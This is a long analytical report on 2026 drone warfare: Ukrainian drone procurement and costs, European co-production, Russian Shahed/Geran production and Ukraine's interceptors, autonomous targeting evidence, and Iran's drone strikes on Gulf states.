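Procurement data from October give a better idea of progress. The defence ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many, as Powers reported in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The headline is wrong on two counts, because the figure measures deliveries rather than production, and the rise was almost 270 per cent, not 370.

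The agency was due to deliver 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). If its deliveries grew 3.7 times over the full year, they would reach nearly 9 million. This is a rough check, since the agency may have taken over purchases that other bodies used to make. But it suggests that the 7 million target is realistic and that the independent analysts cited by TechRadar (2026), who expected 5 or 6 million in 2026, were too cautious.

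Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (UNN, *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026*, 2026), so even 9 million drones would not give Ukraine a clear lead in numbers.

### Why the average drone costs €3,300

Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine allocated around €30 billion for the 9 million drones:

€30 billion ÷ 9 million ≈ €3,300 per drone

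That is an average of about $3,700 per drone, roughly ten times the $300 to $400 that Just Security gives for an FPV drone. The average is high because a few types cost hundreds of times more than the rest. Defence Blog puts long-range strike drones at $110,000 to $300,000. Komersant's *Over 14,000 drones for the front lines* (2026) reports that reconnaissance quadcopters cost the army between 143,000 and 219,000 hryvnias in 2026, very roughly $3,400 to $5,200.

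A simplified example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose Ukraine bought only $400 FPV drones and $200,000 long-range drones, and that x is the long-range share:

200,000x + 400(1 − x) = 3,700, so x ≈ 0.017

Long-range drones would then make up less than 2 per cent of the drones bought but nearly 90 per cent of the spending. Their actual share of spending must be smaller, because the real purchases also include bombers, interceptors and reconnaissance drones. Even so, the number of drones of each type a country buys is a poor guide to how it divides its spending.

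The average price has also risen. OSW reports that the government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones in 2024 for 114 billion hryvnias, or about 71,000 hryvnias ($1,700) each. One likely reason is a shift towards more expensive types, such as fibre-optic drones. In less than four months of 2026 the army received 92 per cent as many of these as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The price of optical fibre rose so fast that the government had to create a way to adjust contracts already signed, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine explained in *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026).

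### Many firms and one main buyer

OSW counted 41 new aerospace companies in Ukraine in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. The official category includes makers of crewed aircraft, but drones account for almost all of the growth. More than 500 companies now make drones, according to Just Security, and 40 to 50 of them lead the market. Private firms make about 90 per cent of FPV drones, and the state's main role is to buy them.

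At first, volunteers raised money for drones that the army had failed to order, and many people assembled them in home workshops. An industry spread over hundreds of small sites is hard to destroy from the air, and a small workshop can build exactly what one unit wants. But the quality varied, and Ukraine's drone forces had more than 250 models. In December 2024 the government began to require certificates and expert assessments for each model. OSW writes that this slowed urgent purchases and gave officials new opportunities for corruption.

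In June 2025 the defence ministry opened an online marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, where combat units choose drones and the purchasing agency pays for them and arranges delivery. Items in stock arrive in nine days on average. In less than five months of 2026, units received 485,000 drones and other items worth 31.4 billion hryvnias through it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026).

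The marketplace handles only a small part of the money, although it is often described as central to the Ukrainian system. The agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, more than ten times the value of the marketplace deliveries. Since March, the ministry has used combat data to rank drones for direct purchase. The General Staff combines the ranking with requests from units to draw up a list, and the agency orders what is on it. One source of data is ePoints, which units earn for confirmed hits and can spend on more equipment. Soldiers therefore influence most purchases through their results and requests, without placing the orders themselves.

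This method favours drones that already work at the front. A new design has no combat record, so its maker presumably has to sell some units through the marketplace or give some away before the design can rank well.

Manufacturers also learn directly from soldiers. Engineers work alongside combat units and send back modified drones within weeks, while a standard European certification can take years. Some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before flying them. According to Just Security, this is because a jamming technique can become useless within a month, so a design that suits one month's conditions may not suit the next. For the same reason, units sometimes wait months for equipment that is out of date when it arrives.

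### The money to use the factories

For most of the war Ukraine could make more drones than it could afford. Oleksandr Kamyshin, an adviser to Zelensky, said in March 2025 that manufacturers could build 5 million FPV drones a year but had made only 2 million in 2024 because they lacked government contracts, according to Scroll.media. Three months later Zelensky told a NATO industry forum that Ukraine could make about 8 million uncrewed systems of all types but did not have the money, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine can manufacture eight million unmanned systems annually, says Zelensky*. The army needed more drones. OSW estimates that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed around 2,500.

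The EU is lending Ukraine up to €90 billion over two years, and part of the loan pays for drones. The EU paid €3.9 billion for drones on 30 June 2026 and another €1 billion on 15 July. On 7 October it paid €1.2 billion for drones, their ammunition and missiles, as Powers reported in *EU provides Ukraine 1.2 billion euros for drones and missiles* (2026). A further €1.71 billion in November also covered air defence, according to Singsit's *Ukraine gets $1.9bn from EU to fund drones, ammunition and air defence* (2026). These four payments total €7.8 billion, though not all of it was for drones.

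In September, Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, said that Ukraine still had a €23 billion gap in defence funding and needed the money partly to keep drone supplies stable (prm.ua, 2026). A few weeks later, Powers reported that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available for 2026 remained unused. The European Commission checks the contracts behind each request for drone money (European Commission, *Commission disburses €3.9 billion for drones*, 2026), so Ukraine can be short of cash while billions wait for contracts that meet the rules. By late 2026, slow contracting was probably as much of a constraint as lack of money.

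Skilled workers are scarce too. More than 120,000 IT and engineering professionals have left Ukraine since 2022, according to Just Security, and one large defence company in Kyiv has over 700 unfilled technical jobs. The industry also has one dominant customer, so orders would drop suddenly if the war ended. Ukraine has opened ten weapons export offices in Europe, which could replace some of that demand.

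### How much comes from abroad

The defence ministry says that 95 per cent of the drones its agency buys are made in Ukraine. This figure covers only where the finished drones are made, and their motors, batteries and chips may be imported. There is no reliable public figure for the imported share of a drone's value.

The most commonly used figure for Ukraine's dependence on Chinese drone parts is Just Security's, which is that almost 89 per cent of Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components. This is a share of companies, so a firm that imports one cheap chip counts the same as a firm that imports nearly all its parts. For optical fibre, OSW reports a share of the product itself, with around 90 per cent of the fibre on the market coming from China.

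Under the rules of the EU loan, manufacturers in the EU, Ukraine or Norway must supply 65 per cent of the value of a weapon's components unless Ukraine obtains an exemption, according to The Kyiv Independent. By July the EU had agreed to Ukraine's request for an exemption covering Chinese drone parts. This suggests that some Ukrainian drones would have failed the test because more than a third of their component value came from elsewhere, though it does not show how many. Some manufacturers have already replaced their foreign suppliers. Vyriy, one of the larger firms, makes FPV drones entirely from Ukrainian-sourced parts, according to DroneXL (2026).

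Ukraine also imports complete drones, including nearly 600,000 light ones from China in 2024, according to OSW. Most were camera drones, which soldiers use for reconnaissance or to drop small explosives. China's control over these supplies matters to every country that wants to make drones, including Russia.

### Do drones cause most Russian losses?

Ukraine's security council says that FPV drones inflict 60 per cent of the Russian army's losses. It doesn't give a method for this figure or say whether "losses" means soldiers, vehicles or both. OSW, citing the *New York Times*, says that drones of all types cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties, killed and wounded together. The two figures are compatible if drones other than FPVs, such as bombers, account for the difference.

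Other percentages sound similar but measure different things. Scroll.media quotes an official who said that drones carry out 80 per cent of strikes, a figure that includes the many strikes that miss. OSW also writes that drones destroy nearly 85 per cent of Russian targets at the front, but it cites an article about a French general's remarks. Khmara's claim that up to 90 per cent of Ukraine's battlefield success depends on drones cannot be checked.

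Ukraine's own forces supply most of the underlying records, and drone strikes are unusually easy for them to count. An attack drone sends back video until just before it hits, while a mine or artillery shell normally records nothing. Units also earn points for drone strikes, which gives them a reason to record each one carefully. Both effects probably inflate the share that officials attribute to drones, but it is unclear by how much.

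The absolute numbers are at least plausible. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that by mid-July 2026 drones had struck more than 800,000 verified targets that year and helped kill or seriously wound about 167,000 Russian soldiers. At the rate Zelensky gave, 10 million a year, Ukraine would have made a little over 5 million drones in that time. That is roughly one target for every six or seven drones, close to the 15 to 20 per cent hit rate that Ukrainian operators report for average pilots. The comparison is rough because some drones fly many missions and others were still in storage.

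If drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of casualties, the remaining 20 to 30 per cent understates how much other weapons, including artillery, mines, bombs and rifles, contribute. OSW describes a front more than 1,200 kilometres long, crossed by fortifications and minefields that restrict Russian movement and push soldiers into small, scattered groups. Drones are very effective against such groups. A soldier who avoids a minefield and is then killed by a drone counts only as a drone casualty, even though the mines helped to put him there. Artillery and anti-tank missiles also stop Russian breakthroughs, partly by hitting supply routes.

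The share of casualties caused by drones also depends on what other weapons Ukraine had. The security council says that FPV drones appeared in 2023 in response to a shortage of shells. An army with plenty of artillery would probably use fewer drones, and they would cause a smaller share of casualties, but it might fight just as well.

Drones also let Ukraine defend the front with fewer soldiers, one of their main benefits and one that casualty figures don't capture. According to OSW, Ukrainian military sources say that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that dozens of soldiers in trenches used to defend. Because Ukraine struggles to recruit, this may matter as much as the number of Russians killed. OSW still expects drones to complement conventional weapons, and the evidence supports that view better than the idea that drones alone hold the front.

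### European partners: shared designs, separate factories

Much of the money European governments have spent on drone production has gone to Ukraine. The EU's October payment, for example, was for weapons made by Ukrainian entities. This spending suggests that drone production is not simply a race between states, in which each government would fund its own factories and keep its designs to itself.

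The clearest attempt at joint production is the EU–Ukraine Drone Deal of 15 July 2026, which followed nine agreements between Ukraine and individual countries, according to Großwald's *The EU and Ukraine Sign Their First Bloc-Wide Drone Deal*. Ukraine contributes designs that have worked in combat, and Europe contributes factories out of reach of Russia's nightly strikes. The European Commission's *EU launches Ukraine defence industrial partnership, Drone Deal and disburses €1 billion* describes a plan for joint ventures, with joint production by the end of 2026. The founding members are nine EU and nine Ukrainian companies. The deal is a framework for cooperation and does not order any drones.

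Britain and Germany have made firmer commitments. Britain promised to supply at least 120,000 drones in 2026, mostly from companies based in Britain, and deliveries had begun by April, according to Rozouvan's *UK MoD to supply 120,000 UAVs to Ukraine in 2026* (2026). Germany is to pay for 50,000 drones, one of the largest known Western orders of strike drones for Ukraine, according to Радіо Свобода's *Німеччина оплатить для України 50 тисяч дронів*. The two commitments total at least 170,000 drones, or about 2 per cent of the 9 million Ukraine plans to buy. This small share suggests that a commander in Ukraine's drone forces was right when he said, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, that he expected the growth in 2026 to be mainly domestic.

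Auterion, which makes drone software, and the Ukrainian company Airlogix plan to make more than 5,000 medium-range drones a year in Germany through a joint venture, using Auterion's AI guidance. When the partners described the venture in February, it had not delivered any drones, but Ukraine had already requested thousands and the partners expected the first deliveries in 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Auterion, Airlogix to produce 5,000 UASs annually as part of JV* (2026). The German defence ministry coordinates delivery, and the drones also meet German army requirements, so the same factory could later supply Germany. This is probably the best example of states pooling production, though a small one.

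France's drone production figures are mostly targets. Loeve and Guillaume reported in *France’s drone production shifts from policy ambition to factory floor* (2026) that at least six partnerships between the country's car and defence industries were announced in the first seven months of 2026. Renault and the defence company Thales aim to make up to 1,000 attack drones a month from 2027. Delair, a French drone maker, and the German car supplier Schaeffler aimed to make about 100 drones a day by November 2026. Forvia, another car supplier, was considering a plant for 1,000 interceptor drones a month. If all three plans succeed, they could produce about 60,000 drones a year, which Ukraine would make in just over two days at the rate Zelensky gave. More than half of the French total would come from the Delair line.

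French officials do not expect to need large numbers of drones soon, but they want factories that can raise production quickly in a crisis. Comparing French output with Ukraine's wartime output is therefore a little unfair. Carmakers know how to make complicated products cheaply in large numbers, but they have less experience of changing a design every few weeks, which Ukrainian manufacturers have found just as important.

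The largest number announced is from Orqa, a Croatian drone maker, which says it will raise its annual capacity from 290,000 to 500,000 "products" by the end of 2026, according to a company press release carried by sUAS News, *Orqa Manufacturing Capacity Rises to 500K Products Annually at HQ* (2026). The figure may include components, which Orqa also makes, and it measures capacity rather than sales. Orqa has agreed to make interceptor drones with the Ukrainian firm General Cherry, and it advertises a supply chain that does not depend on China.

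Governments compete over where drones and their parts are made. The EU loan's component rule keeps most of the money with European and Ukrainian manufacturers, and Britain had to negotiate to take part. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that Guntram Wolff of the European Policy Centre wants Europe to shift more orders to its own firms. The French supplier Valeo will make drone motors in France, and its head gave national sovereignty as the reason.

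Drones will cost more to make in several small national factories than in one large shared plant. But a government that expects to need drones in a war has good reason to want a factory at home, because a neighbour might keep its output for itself. European states are therefore sharing designs and paying for Ukraine's production while building separate capacity at home. They are competing for factories and contracts much more than trying to outproduce one another.

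## Russia's long-range attack drones and Ukraine's interceptors

Most of the weapons in Russia's air raids on Ukrainian cities and factories belong to one family of drones. Russia bought the Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone, from Iran in 2022 and learned to build it at home as the Geran-2. Ukraine eventually found a cheap way to shoot it down, and in 2026 Russia moved much of its production to faster, jet-powered models. Both sides had to make drones in very large numbers and keep changing the designs.

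### From Iranian imports to a Russian factory

After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia needed far more drones than it could make, so it sent officials to Iran to inspect the Shahed line. The first deliveries reportedly arrived by August, according to CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (2026). Iran then sent advisers, production equipment and a first supply of parts to help Russia set up a factory in Yelabuga (also called Alabuga), an industrial zone in Tatarstan about 1,000 kilometres from the Ukrainian border.

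Russia took over production in stages. The plan was for about 6,000 drones by August 2025. Iran would deliver 600 complete drones. Yelabuga would make only the airframes for another 1,300, then both the airframes and the major components for the last 4,000.

The factory grew quickly, partly because Russia took over two large halls that were already under construction. CSIS judges from satellite images that regular production had begun by September 2023. The complex has since grown to as many as 116 buildings, with housing for about 20,000 people. Media outlets report that North Korea is supplying 12,000 workers, though CSIS could not establish what they do.

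The Shahed's simple airframe also helped. The United States has copied the drone too, and its version went from concept to readiness in roughly 18 months, according to *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. American programmes usually take six years.

### Launches, output and the target of 1,000 a day

Russia launched about 130 Shaheds a week until September 2024 and about 1,100 a week at the peak six months later, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, which uses Ukrainian air force data. *Iran's Drone Advantage* gives the same two rates but dates them about half a year too early, to March and September 2024.

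The rate then levelled off at around 5,000 a month from May 2025, according to CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October*. It rose again to an average of 240 a day in March and April 2026, by Re: Russia's count (2026). Launches peaked at nearly 7,500 in May 2026, according to the researcher Kyle Glen in The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). By July the monthly total had fallen below 5,000.

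Russia's target for 2026 was up to 1,000 Geran-2 drones a day. Estimates of actual output are much lower. CSIS cites reports of more than 5,500 drones a month from Yelabuga, or about 180 a day, but stresses that satellite images cannot confirm a production rate. In August Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month, according to Aris (2026), *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*. HUR also judged that Russia was now making more jet models than Geran-2s. If both estimates are right, Russia's combined output of the two types was below 6,000 a month, or under 200 a day, about a fifth of the target.

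HUR has an interest in how people see Russian strength, but the launch figures are consistent with its account. Even in May, Russia launched only about 240 drones a day. Russia may also have dropped the target, because it applied to a model that its factories were moving away from.

Analysts disagree about why launches fell in June. Trench Art's *Ukrainian Cruise Missiles Blew Up A Critical Factory* (2026) attributes the drop to the destruction of VNIIR-Progress, a Russian plant. Analysts cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's drone barrages slowed in June* (2026) pointed to disrupted launch sites in Crimea and to factories retooling to build jet models. Ukraine's air force counted five times as many jet drones in July as in June, which supports the retooling explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

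### Foreign parts in a sanctioned economy

In autumn 2026 a new version of the jet-powered Geran-5, the K5-K, landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, took it apart and counted 93 foreign-made electronic components, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. DroneXL (2026) reported that HUR's public database listed 5,534 foreign components from 190 Russian weapons by March, and that American manufacturers made half of the foreign components in the Geran-3, an earlier jet model. DW reported that a Geran-5 contained transistors from the German company Infineon.

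Counting components is a poor way to measure how much Russia depends on each country, because a transistor that costs a few cents counts the same as a computer. A part's brand name also doesn't identify who sold it to Russia. According to CSIS, Russia first bought electronics through shell companies and third countries, then turned increasingly to China. HUR has identified about 200 Chinese-made parts in Russian weapons, and the Geran-3's engine was a small Chinese turbojet, the Telefly JT80.

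Sanctions make these parts more expensive and slower to obtain but have not kept them out of Russia. Russia has also learned to make some substitutes, such as the copy of a Chinese antenna that the K5-K carries. CSIS accepts that Western governments cannot stop the flow of components and recommends making it more costly.

### From jamming to cheap interceptors

Geran-2 drones fly at only 150 to 180 kilometres an hour, so Ukraine could hit many of them with gun crews on trucks. It also built a network of tens of thousands of acoustic sensors to track the drones by the sound of their engines. But Russia launched so many that shooting at each one used up scarce ammunition and missiles. Ukraine therefore relied increasingly on jamming their satellite navigation, which made them miss.

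Russia responded with antennas that have up to 16 receiving elements, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. By comparing the signal at each element, the antenna can suppress signals from the jammer's direction while still receiving the satellites' signals. Russia also added cameras and modems to some drones so that crews could change the drones' course in flight.

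Ukraine then needed a cheap way to destroy the drones, and from late 2024 it concentrated on interceptors, which C-UAS Hub describes as small, fast quadcopters that ram an attack drone or explode beside it. Radar and acoustic sensors show the crew where to send the interceptor, and onboard machine vision guides it through the last part of the flight. FPV drones use the same kind of terminal guidance, but the sky gives interceptors a simpler background. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) credits this automation with making interceptors much more effective and reducing the skill needed to operate them.

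A typical interceptor, the STING, costs about $2,300. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reports that Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in a year, and that more than 60 per cent of their missions succeed. Officials put output at 950 a day by December 2025. With a Shahed at $35,000, the estimate in CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, the cost-exchange ratio is:

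$2,300 ÷ 0.60 ≈ $3,800 per drone destroyed

$3,800 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 0.11

The defender spends about 11 cents on interceptor drones for each dollar the attacker spends, compared with more than $100 if it uses a Patriot missile. The 11-cent figure leaves out crews, radars and sensors, so the true ratio is higher, but it probably still favours Ukraine.

Cheap interceptors still require a large industry. Re: Russia's daily averages imply that Russia launched roughly 54,000 drones in 2025, so Ukraine made nearly two interceptors for every drone launched at it. Ukraine needs so many partly because interceptors have a short range and Russia chooses where to attack, so Ukraine has to keep some near every likely target.

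By February 2026, interceptors were destroying about one in three of the drones Ukraine brought down, according to its air force (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). The overall interception rate also rose. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, tracks this rate monthly, and Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* gives its figures for late 2025.

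| Period | Drones covered | Share stopped | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | All | 84% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| December 2025 | All | 81% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | All | 87% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| May 2026 | Mostly propeller | About 95% at the peak | The Kyiv Independent |
| September 2026 | Jet | About 55% | President Zelensky |
| December 2026 | Jet | At least 80% | Commander-in-chief Drapatyi |
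| December 2026 | Propeller | 95–100% | Commander-in-chief Drapatyi |

All of these figures depend on Ukrainian military reports. Meduza notes that Ukrainian officials are also fighting an information war, though photographs of wreckage and videos of interceptions support the general picture.

### Jet engines

Russia's answer was speed. An electric quadcopter that can catch a Geran-2 usually cannot catch a drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour.

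| Model | Reported from | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 | 2022 | Propeller | 150–180 |
| Geran-3 | Early 2025 | Jet | 300–370 |
| Geran-4 | By May 2026 | Jet | Up to 500 |
| Geran-5 | January 2026 | Jet | 450–600 |
| Geran-5 K5-K | Autumn 2026 | Jet | Over 450, reportedly up to 1,000 in some manoeuvres |

The speeds come mainly from HUR, as reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence shows Russian jet drone components* (2025) for the Geran-3, Rozouvan's *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components* (2026) for the Geran-4, and ArmyInform's *Intelligence reveals characteristics and component base of Russia's new Geran-5 UAV* (2026) for the Geran-5. HUR considers the K5-K a small cruise missile. The K5-K's range is about 1,000 kilometres, half that of the Geran-2.

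An industry representative told Janes (2026) that jet drones made up around 15 per cent of the total in June 2026. On the night before 2 December, they made up 52 of the 77 drones in Russia's wave (Vivdych, 2026).

The switch to jet drones let more drones through even though Russia launched fewer. If Ukraine stopped 90 to 95 per cent of the 7,500 drones Russia launched in May, between 375 and 750 got past its defences. In September Russia launched 2,730 jet drones and Ukraine stopped about 55 per cent, so roughly 1,230 got past.

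But jet drones cost several times as much as the Geran-2, so whether they are worth it depends on how many Ukraine can stop. When Ukraine stops 95 per cent of propeller drones and 55 per cent of jet drones, a jet drone is nine times as likely to get through (45 ÷ 5), so Russia gets more drones through for its money if a jet drone costs less than nine times as much. If Ukraine stops 80 per cent of jet drones, the figure that Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, gave on 6 December, the break-even price falls to four times that of a propeller drone. Jet drones could cost more or less than that, so by December they may have lost most of their cost advantage. Russia apparently expects them to remain useful. Zelensky said that captured documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to Fratsyvir (2026), *Russia plans to spend $12 billion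 on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*.

Ukraine's recovery to shooting down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones has also been expensive. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of the drones, and that Ukraine has trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for the fighters. He called even the 20 per cent that are not shot down a "bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

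Ukraine has few faster interceptors so far. It put its first jet-powered interceptor into service in August. In October it was testing five high-speed types and expected to have made about 400 of one of them by the end of the month, according to Taradiuk (2026), *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones*. Russia was launching that many jet drones every four or five days. Zelensky blamed a shortage of engines, most of which Ukraine imports. An engineer on one programme told The Kyiv Independent that the faster prototypes cost little more than the old interceptors, which would restore Ukraine's cost advantage if factories could make enough of them.

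The Geran-3 reached Russian forces in early 2025, and Russia had stopped making it by August 2026. Ukraine's quadcopter interceptors went from a minor role to a main defence in little more than a year, but within months Russia's new drones were too fast for them. A large stock of Geran-3s or quadcopter interceptors would have quickly lost much of its value. Ukraine still can't stop making the slow interceptors, because Russia could go back to sending cheap Geran-2s. The defender has to produce for both the old and new threats, while the attacker loses output whenever it retools.

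### Drones that can look for their own targets

Jamming has also pushed Russia towards drones that need neither satellites nor a radio link. In the fullest account, a 2026 investigation, the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute trace the work to Russian drone makers and university researchers. In 2023 the co-founder of the drone maker Albatross told Russia's defence ministry about talks with an AI developer on guidance for FPV drones.

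AIN and Molfar distinguish navigation from terminal guidance and target recognition. A module called Susanin, found in the Geran-4 and Geran-5, helps a drone reach a place that someone has already chosen. It navigates by matching camera images to stored pictures, as some long-range Ukrainian drones do. American Tomahawk missiles used a similar method in the 1980s. The equivalent unit in a Russian cruise missile weighs about 20 kilograms, but a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work. Kryzhanivska puts the computer's cost at about $100. Other software guides the drone during its final approach to the target. A more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, can also detect and classify possible targets. AIN and Molfar argue that Russia needs no new hardware to let a drone with such a computer attack without a person's approval.

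The best physical evidence that Russia has done so comes from a different and smaller drone. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Investigators found a Jetson Orin and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage, according to Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Ukrainian officials consider these the first civilian deaths from an experimental Russian drone with autonomous targeting, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The software is good evidence of what the drone could do, but the claim that it chose this target by itself is inferred from the software and the circumstances.

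The evidence is weaker for the strikes on Kyiv on 2 December. According to УНН's *рф випустила по Києву близько 30 реактивних дронів* (2026), Russia sent 29 jet drones at the city in about five hours of daylight, and Ukraine's air force said most resembled the Geran-5. A later count in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) gave 35 drones and ten dead. The drones damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy.

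Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, inferred from the scattered hits that the drones had chosen targets themselves. He explained in NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) that Ukraine jams both satellite navigation and radio control over the capital, which leaves a drone only its onboard guidance. His inference is plausible, but drones that had lost navigation could also have hit buildings at random, and Russian planners could have picked some of the places in advance. The K5-K that HUR examined had a modem as well as Susanin, so a person may be able to steer it where jamming is weak. No published examination of wreckage from 2 December establishes which explanation is correct.

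Kryzhanivska also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin's claim that Russia attacks in daylight to test and calibrate its optical guidance. Cameras work better in daylight, but Russia has other reasons to attack then. Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv's air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026) describes daytime waves since late August that exhaust Kyiv's defences and disrupt the city.

If Beskrestnov is right, jamming over a city protects the power station or barracks that Russia aimed at, but the drone may then dive at whatever its software recognises. AIN and Molfar warn that an attacker with enough drones could tolerate an error rate of 25 per cent. Those errors would put the city's residents in serious danger.

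### Power, industry and morale

The clearest result of Russia's drone attacks is the damage to Ukraine's power supply. Between 2022 and November 2025, Ukraine lost around 70 per cent of its generating capacity, according to a report cited by UK Defence Journal. Drones were only partly responsible, because Russia uses them alongside cruise and ballistic missiles, and the figure may also include power stations that Russia occupies. In the winter of 2026, Russia was again attacking power and water supplies, along with bridges, according to Shandra's *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine* (2026).

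The strikes have done less to stop Ukraine's war industry. Russia has hit warehouses, petrol stations, data centres and telecommunications sites, but Ukraine's drone output has kept growing, partly because its manufacturers are spread across hundreds of small sites.

CSIS calls the campaign a punishment strategy, meant to wear down civilians until their government negotiates on Russia's terms. Harm to civilians has increased along with the use of jet drones. Kyiv had civilian casualties on 16 of the first 24 days of September 2026, and Meduza describes normal life there as coming to a standstill. The United Nations counted 95 per cent more civilian deaths from all weapons across Ukraine in October than a year earlier.

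Ukraine's interest in an "air ceasefire", a mutual halt to strikes on energy and transport, suggests that Russia's strikes are hurting it, and Vladimir Putin cites that interest as proof that the drones are working. But the halt would also protect Russian refineries and railways from Ukrainian drones, and more than two years after Russia began to increase its launches, Ukraine had not accepted Russia's terms.

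## The 2026 Iran war: cheap drones against expensive interceptors

In 2026 Iran itself used the Shahed-136 in a war, against enemies who were much richer than Ukraine and controlled the air over much of Iran. Although the drones were much cheaper than the interceptors, American and Gulf forces seem to have fired few of their most expensive interceptors at them, and the shortage of interceptors that followed was mostly due to Iran's ballistic missiles. The war is therefore weaker evidence than many writers claim that cheap drones can exhaust a defender who relies on expensive missiles.

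### What Iran launched

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* recorded 867 drones and 339 missiles fired at the Gulf states on 1 March, the heaviest day of the first week. By 2 March the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had reported 689 drones. A ceasefire on 8 April ended the large barrages, but it collapsed in July. In early December the United States was still blockading Iranian shipping, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

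The fullest count by country, in Long War Journal's *Iran’s war against regional states*, runs to the April ceasefire.

| Country | Drones | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2,256 | 563 |
| Kuwait | 852 | 369 |
| Saudi Arabia | About 612 | 68 |
| Bahrain | At least 523 | At least 194 |
| Jordan | 125 | 166 |
| Qatar | 69 | 196 |
| Total | About 4,440 | About 1,560 |

Bahrain published only the number it shot down. The table leaves out Israel, and also Iraq, Oman and Syria, which gave no totals.

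The Saudi figure is probably too low, because Saudi Arabia had already counted 1,006 drones by 30 March, according to TRT World. Using that number brings the total for the six countries to about 6,390 drones and missiles, close to the 6,413 that the Turkish news agency Anadolu had added up from official statistics by 9 April, as 961today reported. Iran therefore probably launched between 4,400 and 4,900 drones at Arab states in less than six weeks, about as many as Russia launches at Ukraine in a month. By November the total for the Gulf states had passed 7,000 drones and missiles, according to the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, cited in *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations* (Kossaify, 2026).

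Iran used drones and missiles for somewhat different purposes. In the first week, drones made up about 85 per cent of the weapons aimed at the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where many of the targets were ports, refineries and oil fields. Missiles made up 68 per cent of the weapons aimed at Qatar, which hosts the largest American base in the region. CSIS concludes that Iran used drones to keep up the pressure cheaply and saved missiles for targets where speed or certainty mattered more.

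One drone that came down in the UAE appears to have been a Russian Geran-2. Its serial markings pointed to a factory in Izhevsk, and it carried a jam-resistant Russian navigation system. Russia, which once bought this type of drone from Iran, may therefore have begun supplying it to Iran.

### How many got through

There is no complete count of the drones that got past the defences. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia reported only interceptions, and the UAE stopped reporting interceptions after 9 March. The best figures are from the first five days, when the UAE detected 941 drones and shot down 876, or 93 per cent, according to Reuters. The other 65 fell on its territory. If the same share got through until the ceasefire, about 155 drones came down in the UAE. Qatar stopped only 24 of 39. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives interception rates of 80 to 90 per cent for drones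 and missiles together in some Gulf states, but stresses that the United States had not verified them.

In the same five days the UAE detected 189 ballistic missiles, only one of which landed on its territory. So nearly everything that landed there was a drone, though some of the drones may have crashed harmlessly, and a ballistic missile carries a much larger warhead.

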